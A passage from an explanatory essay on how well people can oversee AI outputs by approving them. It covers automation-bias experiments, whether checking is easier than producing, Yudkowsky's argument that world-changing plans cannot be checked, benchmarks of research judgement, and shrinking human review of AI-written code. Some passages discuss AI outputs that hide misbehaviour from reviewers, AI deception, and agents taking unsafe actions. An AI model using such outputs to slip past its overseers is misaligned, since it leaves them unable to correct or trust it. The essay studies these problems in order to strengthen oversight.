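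| Third, bonus and feedback | 57.7% | 92.2% | 0.63 |

Without a bonus and feedback, a participant's acceptance was little or no evidence that the chatbot was right. The time limit seems to have made acceptance useless as evidence, although the difference between the timed and untimed groups was not statistically significant.

The 73.2% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. People chose when to consult it, and may have done so mostly on puzzles they couldn't solve. Many would also have thought of the tempting answer themselves. The first experiment gives a fairer measure because it randomly assigned people to work with or without the chatbot. Those without it got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, so bad advice lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

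Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave think that fluent, confident wording makes people less wary. That is plausible, but the experiments did not compare such wording with hesitant or clumsy wording, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from style.

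### Saying no without a reason

These mechanisms could affect even someone who was free to refuse. In an organisation, refusing usually has drawbacks for the approver too. The grid director, for example, could not give her board a specific reason for refusing.

The director's best answer is also the same every time, because nothing she sees in an output changes her estimate of how likely it is to be bad. Suppose a good relay scheme saves the grid company €10 million and a bad one costs it €500 million. Approving saves money on average if fewer than one scheme in 51 is bad. She should approve every scheme if she believes the AI does better than that, and reject every scheme if she believes it does worse. AI systems that people use at work are usually right, so approving will be the better choice for many routine outputs.

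The approver's own interests may also push her to approve. If she refuses, the company loses the savings this year, whereas a blackout caused by approving may come long after she has retired or not at all. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that approvers should not benefit from the output they approve or have productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Neither the students in Skitka's flight tasks nor the people solving puzzles had to defend a refusal to a manager, so the results may understate the pressure a real approver feels to say yes.

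### How the ability to judge wears away

Some approvers could once have judged the work but have since lost the skill. Bainbridge (1983) describes how an experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output oscillate around its target. Such skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may be inexperienced again when she has to take over. The knowledge needed to diagnose faults also fades. Bainbridge also warns that the first people to monitor an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it by hand, which their successors will not have had the chance to learn.

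Programmers may now face the same difficulty. In a 2026 randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with an AI assistant did worse on a test of what they had learned than those who learned without one. The trial covered a short period of learning, so it is evidence that people can fail to acquire a skill, not that experienced programmers lose one. Shaw and Nave cite evidence of loss among experts from endoscopy studies, in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at diagnosis without it.

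Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent asks its user to approve one step after another until she stops paying close attention. Because the agent does the work, she has fewer chances to look for evidence or solve problems herself, and she gradually loses the knowledge she would need to spot an error. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train later systems on them. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour outputs of that kind, which are harder to scrutinise. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the AI being dishonest.

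Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions, often partway through a long plan. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't establish how large the loss is.

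The cited evidence for fatigue is stronger than the cited evidence that approving work, in itself, destroys skill. Much of the cited research concerns people who used AI to do their own work, such as writing essays or programming. It is relevant to an agent's user, who is often both worker and approver, but less relevant to a manager who signs off work she never did herself. The fall in refusals during Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it probably reflects habit or tiredness. A break might reverse that, but it would not restore a skill lost over several years. To test whether approving destroys skill, an organisation could plant comparable errors over several years and compare how many are caught by people who only approve work and by people who still do some of it by hand.

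### When people resist the machine

Approvers don't always give in. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a later experiment that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this correlation after the experiment, and careful pilots may just be more inclined to feel accountable. There is therefore little reason to expect that requiring a signature would make a careless approver careful.

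Shaw and Nave had more success with money and feedback. In their third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while other participants rejected 20.0%, and they followed its right answers slightly more often. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since general distrust of the chatbot would have made them reject more of both. But this group received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

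People also reject good advice. Shaw and Nave mention earlier research in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. The In-Mind article concludes that people both over-rely and under-rely on AI, and that human involvement tends to make an AI's decisions less accurate. An approver who has just read about a blackout might turn down the next five schemes, including four good ones, and her approval might be no more reliable than before.

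In the eye-tracking study, readers did better with the AI's false alarms than with the cancers it missed. They correctly cleared 39% of the cancer-free images that the AI had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without the AI. A false alarm marks a place on the image that a reader can examine and dismiss, but when the AI misses a cancer, she has no mark to guide her. An approver may likewise find it easier to reject a risk that an AI has wrongly identified than to notice one it has left out.

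Expertise also helps, as the mammography results show, but it has to cover the output being judged. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts are especially prone to rely too much on AI when the work is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in a new language. The grid company's engineers are experts on relays, but their knowledge comes from schemes with a few fixed rules, and it may make them more comfortable with the new scheme than they should be.

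### What carries over when nobody could find the error

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people don't consult readily accessible evidence against the machine, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Neither form strictly applies to the grid director, because she has no such evidence.

The catch rates in these experiments therefore don't apply to the director. Skitka's students responded to 97% of the unannounced events without the aid, so they clearly had an ability that they lost when they used it. The participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment could solve only 45.8% of the puzzles alone, so they had less ability to lose. An approver who would find no errors without the AI has none to lose. The remedies wouldn't help the director much either. She has no view of her own to write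 down before reading the AI's recommendation. A bonus would give her a reason to look for a fault but wouldn't help her find one, and feedback might come only after a fault had caused a blackout.

The reasons for trusting the machine do carry over and probably become stronger. A radiologist can weigh an AI's record against what she sees in the image, but the director has only the record, the clarity of the AI's report and the trouble that a refusal would cause her. If people feel more confident after consulting an AI even when it is often wrong, an approver may also fail to realise that the output is beyond her. The director knows that she can't judge the scheme, so she can ask for another kind of evidence before she signs, but an approver who wrongly believes she has understood it has no reason to ask.

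Loss of skill could also take away the director's freedom to refuse. Her engineers can't judge the new scheme, but she can turn it down because they can still calculate settings for the old one. If she approves the new scheme and they stop doing those calculations, some will forget how and others will retire. In ten years the company may have nobody who could run the old scheme safely, and her successor may have to approve whatever the AI proposes next.

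## Sorting outputs by how they can be checked, and why plans are hardest

An approver who can't judge an output by reading it may still be able to check it another way, just as someone who doesn't know how a key was cut can try it in the lock. But only some kinds of output can be tested like this, so an organisation that relies on approval needs to know which kind it is asking people to approve.

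### Four classes

The approver first identifies the claim she would rely on if she approved, and asks whether she can check it directly. If an AI proposes a delivery route that visits 60 towns in under 2,000 kilometres, she can tick off the towns and add up the distances without needing to know how the AI found it.

If the approver can't check an output herself, a machine may be able to check it against a specification, which is an exact statement of what the output must do. A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm that every step of a mathematical proof follows, but a person then has to check that the theorem is the one she wanted. If no machine can check the output, someone may be able to try it at small scale. For example, a shop can show a new checkout page to one customer in a hundred and compare the sales.

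All other outputs fall into a fourth class, where people find out whether the output was good only after acting on it, if ever. An example is a 20-year plan for replacing a region's power stations.

The approver has to sort claims, because one document can contain claims of several classes. She can check for herself that the delivery route is under 2,000 kilometres, but if the AI adds that no shorter route exists, she needs software that can rule out all the others. The grid director's relay scheme involves all four classes:

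| Claim about the relay scheme | How the company could check it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| No relay waits for more current than its line can carry | An engineer compares two columns of figures | Direct check |
| For every fault on a list, the nearest relay acts first in the network model | A computer runs each case | Machine check |
| The older breakers open in time in a hard frost | Engineers test a few of them in a cold chamber | Small-scale trial |
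| The scheme will not cause a regional blackout in a kind of storm the region has never had | Nobody can check it beforehand | Known only afterwards |

The approval is only as reliable as the check on the hardest claim it depends on. The director could confirm the first three claims and still have to take the fourth on trust. The first three are still worth confirming, because a scheme that fails any of them is bad. The machine check also depends on the network model. If the model leaves out frost, the check will pass a scheme that fails in frost.

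### Is checking easier than producing?

People who are optimistic about supervising AI often assume that checking work is easier than doing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, makes the more limited claim that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks take longer to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei notes that preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher has an answer key or a programmer has good test cases.

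Computer scientists have an exact version of the idea. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. One such question is whether a van can visit all the towns on a list in under 2,000 kilometres, and the evidence is a route that does so. Finding the route can be far harder than checking it, because the number of possible orders grows enormously with the number of towns. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, is the usual mathematical support for the view that checking is easier than producing.

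John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that the P ≠ NP conjecture supports much less than people think, because it concerns only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Outside NP, producing a solution can be easier than checking one. Wentworth's example is a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. An approver can run a program and wait, but if it is still running after a year, she doesn't know whether it will ever finish.

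When the answer to an NP problem is yes, there is always evidence that is easy to check, but when the answer is no, there may not be. A single simulated blackout proves that the relay scheme has a fault, but to prove that it has none, the company would have to rule out every combination of failures. With 4,000 relays, there are about 8 million pairs and about 10.7 billion groups of three. At one second per simulation, a single computer would take about three months to simulate the pairs and about 340 years to simulate the groups of three.

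### Asking for an answer that is easier to check

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks the halting example matters little to someone delegating work. People find it easier to review papers than to write them, and they often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. An approver also doesn't have to accept a borderline case. If she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is barely over, she can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring more precisely. If she asks for a program that halts and gets one that halts only if ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction, she can ask for one that obviously halts.

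An AI can often make an answer checkable by supplying evidence with it. Suppose it has to produce a 600-digit number that is the product of exactly two primes. It can quickly multiply two 300-digit primes, but an approver who receives only the product would find it very hard to confirm that it qualifies. If she also receives the two factors, a computer can check almost at once that both are prime and that their product is correct.

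Sending work back can produce a worse result, though. The director could ask for a scheme with a few fixed rules that her engineers can follow, and an honest AI could probably design one. But a scheme that simple might lose much of the new scheme's advantage over the old one. For some claims, such as how the grid will behave in an unprecedented storm, there may be no evidence for the AI to supply.

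Wentworth also disputes the everyday examples. Wentworth thinks reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. The BMJ's reviewers, for example, found fewer than three of nine planted errors. Christiano replies that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad output. This is a good reply if the worry is cheating, because a modest risk of being caught can deter a cheat. It is weaker for an honest AI, whose mistakes are unintentional and so can't be deterred. Developers might train it on the errors that reviewers find, but if a reviewer catches only a third of the bad outputs, the rest still get through.

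Christiano's best argument is that a security hole in software is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, which other AI systems could do. Christiano looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and judged that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth answers that people would mostly fail to notice the cases they couldn't follow, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Christiano points out that in software, someone who can't explain a security hole to the approver can still prove it exists by breaking in.

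Wentworth has another objection that is harder to answer. In most fields, much of an expert's skill is knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to, and non-experts don't know these things. Someone who hires a programmer can see that the program works but may not think to ask whether anyone else will be able to modify it. Someone can buy a chair that feels comfortable, get a sore neck after weeks of using it at a desk, and not know why. Wei's own examples include a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build but which a layperson can quickly see is working. The layperson can't see whether the site stores passwords safely. Similarly, an approver who can send back unclear answers still can't ask for a test she doesn't know is missing.

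### Why plans are hardest

Most strategies belong to the fourth class. An approver can tell whether a delivery route is short by looking at it, but whether a 20-year power plan is good depends on how much electricity people will use, what gas will cost, whether voters will accept new pylons and how rival companies will respond. The plan itself will change some of these things. The approver can still judge whether she wants what the plan aims at and is willing to pay for it, and she may know that better than the AI does. But to predict whether the plan will work, she would need a model of the region's economy and politics, and if she had a better one than the AI, she would have little need for its advice.

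People usually learn to judge by seeing how their decisions turn out. This works badly for plans because rejected plans are never carried out. If the director turns down a good plan, she gets no evidence afterwards that it was good.

This also makes it hard to measure how informative her approval is. Suppose, for simplicity, that bad plans always fail and good ones always succeed, and that 5% of the plans she approved have failed. If 5% of all the plans she received were bad, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no information about whether a plan is good. If 10% were bad, the ratio is about 0.47, so her approval cuts the odds that a plan is bad by more than half. The company can't tell from the approved plans alone which is true.

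Bad plans often succeed and good ones sometimes fail, so even the outcome of an approved plan can be weak evidence of its quality. Suppose a bad relay scheme has a 2% chance of causing a regional blackout each year and a good one has a 0.1% chance. The bad scheme would get through ten years without a blackout about 82% of the time, and the good one about 99% of the time. If the director initially thought the scheme was as likely to be bad as good, ten years without a blackout should lower her probability that it is bad only from 50% to about 45%. A blackout would be much stronger evidence, since it is 20 times as likely in any given year under the bad scheme, but it would come only after the approval had failed to prevent it.

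Some strategies are easier to judge. A retail chain that changes its prices every week can compare hundreds of outcomes within a few years and try a new pricing strategy in a few branches first. Plans are hardest to judge when people can carry them out only once, when their effects take years to appear, or when their main danger is a rare disaster.

### Yudkowsky's claim about checkable outputs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took this argument much further in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. He argues that people would have to use an AGI for a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He also claims that if an output is powerful enough for this, people could not check it first and then use it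 safely.

Yudkowsky argues that because people currently can't perform such an act, a plan for one must use something the AI knows and they don't. The plan also takes effect in a world that nobody fully understands, so people can't work out all its results from their own knowledge. He argues that if they could fully predict the effects of an AI's plans, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field. Some of the list concerns an AI that is trying to deceive people, but this argument would apply to an honest one too.

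Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They couldn't work out from the design why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the laws of physics it relies on. They could still switch the machine on and feel the air. But a trial can confirm that something does its job without revealing what else it does. They would not have learned from the cold air that the coolants in many twentieth-century air conditioners damaged the ozone layer.

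Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking is much easier than producing in almost every area of research and development. People who could never design a new computer chip can run experiments on one, and physicists who could never have invented a theory can see that it explains known results. This is true of a great deal of research, but checking can be much easier than producing and still be too hard. The director couldn't check a plan that would take people a thousand years to check, even if it would take them a million to devise.

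Recent results count against the broadest reading of Yudkowsky's claim, which is that people can't check anything important that is beyond their own abilities. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and software can check a proof that hardly anyone understands. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an example closer to Yudkowsky's concerns, in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures in other AI models, including deception and sycophancy. Success was measured with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The agents' best methods did better than those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours, and also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not been optimising for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An approver could rely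 on such tests without understanding why a method works.

These examples do not refute the narrower claim about pivotal acts. A proof's correctness does not depend on an unpredictable world, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure. They consider this work comparatively safe to automate because they can test whether a fix works against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible human's judgment. Yudkowsky is probably right that nobody could fully check a plan to change the whole world before carrying it out, but it is less clear that safety depends on such a plan. Many smaller results, each checkable by people or machines, might together achieve much of what Yudkowsky wants from a single act, although he doubts that anything so weak would be enough.

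The successes are also weak evidence of how well AI plans. Wei's proposed "verifier's law" is that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. If that is right, AI's most impressive results will tend to come from work that people or machines can check, and an approver who has seen an AI prove theorems should not assume that its business strategy is equally good.

### How well experts and AI models judge proposals

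Research proposals are convenient for studying how well people judge plans, because they are short and experts read them often. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who worked separately at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

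Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher had discussed the proposals and was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and traced 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading the proposal, which more careful reading could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, which the researchers couldn't settle by reading.

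For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. To estimate how well other researchers would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the first. The proposal with the higher score was the correct answer 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the correct answer 60% of the time.

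If the labels are right, these figures can be compared with the likelihood ratios of other approvals. Someone who has to choose one proposal from each pair picks the worse one with some probability and the better one with another, and the first divided by the second gives the ratio:

| Who chooses | Agreement with the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, before discussion, same question | 53% | 0.89 |
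| Researchers, strongly confident after discussion, same question | 68% | 0.47 |
| Researchers, the 92 selected pairs | 77% | 0.30 |
| Claude Fable 5, the 92 selected pairs | 60% | 0.67 |

The 77% comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one proposal seemed clearly better, so it overstates how well researchers would agree on ordinary proposals. The model's 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did worse than chance on the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to.

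General progress in AI has not clearly improved performance on this task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. But the test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

The comparison between people and models was not quite even. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. A co-author agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is probably too little to form a considered opinion.

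A more basic limit is that nobody carried out the proposals, so a high score would not show that a model could pick out the research that succeeds. A model that matched every label would be good at predicting what these researchers prefer, and a laboratory could use it in place of their feedback, but it would also share any mistake they had in common. If most of them overrated a fashionable technique, a model that rated it accurately would lose points. Such shared mistakes are unlikely to explain the low scores, since some models' preferences changed considerably when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals.

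Other tests of research judgement also rely on expert opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. The reviewers saw the finished papers, so their scores may partly reflect how the research turned out. This brings the labels closer to what an approver wants to know, but they are still opinions, and a reviewer can mistake a lucky result for a sound idea.

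AI models may be better at some parts of a proposal than others. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. An approver impressed by a careful design could therefore approve a study not worth doing.

To find out whether experts approve the better research proposals, someone would have to carry out a random sample of proposals, including some the experts rejected, and compare the results. A laboratory could do this with small experiments, but a grid company could not do it with 20-year plans because it has only one region to try them on.

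## Approving code that no one has read closely

Software is easier to check than a 20-year power plan, because a company can run a program and see what it does before relying on it. Many programming teams also have an approval step. The author of a change submits it as a pull request, which is a set of edits with a description, and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the main code. AI agents can now write pull requests much faster than people can read them. A good programmer could probably understand most of these changes if she had an afternoon for each, but she may have dozens waiting, and she ends up approving code she has barely looked at.

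### What the reviewer vouches for

A reviewer who approves a change vouches that it does what its users want, that it doesn't let attackers in, and that it fits the rest of the system well enough for other people to keep working on it. Tests can check some of this. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Once written, it can be rerun by a computer for every later change with almost no effort or expense.

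| What the reviewer vouches for | What automatic tests can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | The code gives the right result on the examples someone wrote down | Whether those were the right examples, and what the code does in other cases |
| Security | Known kinds of attack fail | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
| Fit with the rest of the system | Existing features still work | Whether the code relies on a wrong assumption about another part, or will be hard to change later |

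Suppose an electricity company wants to delete online accounts that nobody has used for a year, and asks an AI agent for a program that lists them. The agent writes:

```python
def accounts_to_delete(accounts, today):
    return [a for a in accounts
            if (today - a.last_login).days > 365]
```

The agent also supplies two tests, which check that an account last used 400 days ago is on the list and that one last used 30 days ago is not. The code passes both. But the company's database stores 1 January 1970 as the last login of anyone who has never logged in, including thousands of new customers who have just received their passwords by post. The program would list all their accounts for deletion.

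Close reading might not reveal this fault either. The code does what it appears to do, and a reviewer would see the problem only if she knew how another part of the system records a missing date.

The tests missed the fault because the agent wrote them with the same wrong assumption. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when an AI produces both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The user then has to read the tests instead of the code, to check whether they express what she wanted. They think tests are valuable when someone uses them to state the requirements once and so avoids repeated checking, but note that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI for code.

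### More code than people can read

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on careful review as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the time reviewers have. A team that receives 100 pull requests a week, each needing half an hour, needs 50 hours of review. If its reviewers have only 25 hours, they can leave half the changes unread or give each one half the time it needs. Naito cites evidence of the second outcome from patent offices. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

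The team's records may not show the problem. Suppose 10 of the 100 weekly changes are bad and reviewers catch 6 of them. If the volume doubles and the catch rate halves, 20 changes are bad and reviewers still catch 6. They now miss 14 instead of 4, but a manager who counts the errors found in review will see no difference.

Naito then considers what happens over several years. Suppose the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year, while hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity. The load will eventually exceed capacity, however much spare time the reviewers have at the start. This happens at the time t that satisfies

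(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

where g is the yearly growth of the load, s is starting capacity divided by starting load, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of the starting capacity. The left side grows by the same factor every year and the right side only by the same amount, so the left side always overtakes it.

If the team adds no capacity, a is zero and t = ln s / ln(1 + g). Doubling the starting capacity then adds ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 30% growth a year, that is 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years. A team that starts with twice the capacity it needs, and adds a tenth of that starting capacity every year, can keep up for about 3.9 years. With no further hiring, a permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4 years.

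Naito developed this argument for fields such as patents, court filings and academic peer review, where anyone may submit work and no mechanical check can establish that it is correct. It applies only partly to code. An open-source project may accept pull requests from anyone, much as a patent office accepts applications. But a company decides how many agents it runs, and could slow them to the pace of its reviewers if it were willing to give up some of the speed it bought them for.

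Code also differs from patents because tests can check some of it, so L should be the time a person needs to check the rest. Good tests may reduce that time greatly, but a single reduction, like a single round of hiring, only delays the date when reviewers fall behind. To keep up with 30% growth indefinitely, the team would have to cut the human time per change by about 23% every year. It might manage this for a while by improving its tests and limiting human review to risky changes that make up a shrinking share of the total.

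### How much review the code gets

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares pull requests (proposed code changes) from early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from the nine months to June 2026. It covers 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. Among changes reviewed by a person other than their author, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

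These figures fit Naito's description of fixed capacity spread over more work. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the comment rate would have fallen to 35% of its earlier level. The comparison is rough, because the growth figure is a median across contributors while the comment rates pool all changes. Growth of 183% over two and a quarter years is about 59% a year. At that pace, doubling the reviewers' capacity would offset only a year and a half of growth.

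The share of changes that received any human review fell much less. It stayed at about 80% for changes without detected AI use. It was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with AI use, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. The exception was accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in a quarter, apparently with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, and the share later dropped below 30%, although it was about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. For everyone else, an auditor who checked only whether somebody had approved each change would have noticed little. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline in comments per line only suggestive of reduced attention. It may have other causes, such as AI tools fixing small mistakes before a person sees the code.

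The extra code written with coding agents seems to have slowed down review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of about 700,000 workers at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

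A reviewer who had stopped reading would not ask for more revisions, so this is some evidence that human review at these firms still worked. It is compatible with the open-source figures, since comments per review can rise while comments per line fall if changes get longer. It also suggests a third possible outcome when the load exceeds capacity, in which reviewers keep their standards and the queue grows.

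*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also concludes that human bottlenecks absorb much of the gain before software reaches users. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) gives its main figures, which come from more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. With autonomous agents, developers saved 180% more changes to their code but released only 30% more software. Some of the gap may be work that nobody wanted enough to finish, since Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

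A long queue gives managers a reason to relax the standard, and surveys suggest that many reviewers are already struggling. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Even so, more of them inspected the edits (56%) than relied on automatic tests (38%) when reviewing agents' code.

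Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. At 47% of respondents' organisations, AI agents review their own code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if managers believe their human reviewers are overwhelmed.

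Some reviewers cope by deciding which changes deserve their time. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents wanted a change to have a limited scope, a reason connected to the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, the reviewer has to work out what the change is for and whether it is safe, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". Respondents did not reject a change just because an AI had written it. However, they were describing what they would do in set scenarios, and may be less strict when many changes are waiting.

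### Unread code at the AI laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build the agents, each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, who also quote employees who no longer read much of it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam added that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, described having no real choice but to ask one copy of a model to read what another had written. By roon's account, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

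In an Anthropic report, an employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed Anthropic on its third step, where development is automated and people intervene only for exceptions. He thinks the company is moving towards the fourth step, where Claude starts most of the agents.

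These remarks come from a handful of people, one of them pseudonymous, and don't show how much unread code ends up in products. Selsam was writing a personal statement about the risks of AI and may have picked a striking example. Anthropic's measurements are more systematic but cover something different. As of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve a result without understanding it.

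Some of this code is used to build the next generation of models. If writing it counts as an AI improving itself, the Beijing statement on red lines would require explicit human approval. Bodkin and colleagues argue that such approval is meaningless unless the approver understands the code, and they propose audits of staff understanding. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a good test can substitute for understanding. But an automatic test is unlikely to cover a new training method as well as it covers a payment form.

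### The case for reading less

A defender of unread code could reply that line-by-line reading was never a reliable way to catch defects. The 39% catch rate in the Python study by Dissanayake and colleagues implies a likelihood ratio of 0.61 at best. Participants' own tests exposed the defect in about half of the cases, so a reviewer with an hour might find more defects by testing awkward inputs than by reading every line. On this view, a company should put its effort into tests, release changes gradually, and undo the ones that cause trouble.

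InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes several layers of automatic checks and AI review at Anthropic, with human approval depending on how risky the change is. Anthropic aims to save reviewers' time without causing more incidents. At OpenAI, Brian Yang's team built the advertising product for ChatGPT with no human-written code. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), the team relied on layers of testing, isolated environments that limited the damage agents could do, and batch reviews of pull requests. Yang also reported sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents, and advised other companies to adopt the approach gradually.

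The final layer in such a system is monitoring and rollback, a small trial that the company can reverse. Suppose a company with a million users tries a new version on 10,000 of them and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the true failure rate is probably at most 3 in 10,000. A full release should therefore harm at most about 300 people, which may be a better guarantee than anyone could give by reading the code.

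But the guarantee covers only failures that someone notices during the trial and that restoring the old version would fix. The electricity company's customers who have never logged in would not notice at first that their accounts were gone, and restoring the old program would not bring the accounts back. If a change lets an attacker copy customers' addresses, the monitoring screen may still show no failures. A reviewer's limited time is therefore probably best used on changes that can delete data, expose it or spend money, because a trial and a rollback offer the least protection there.

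Reading the code also familiarizes a second person with it, which tests can't do. If the program fails at night, she may be able to repair it. Bodkin and colleagues cite 2014 research on open-source projects in which the level of participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. That is evidence for review, but the correlation may exist because careful teams both review more and write better code.

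### Have defects increased?

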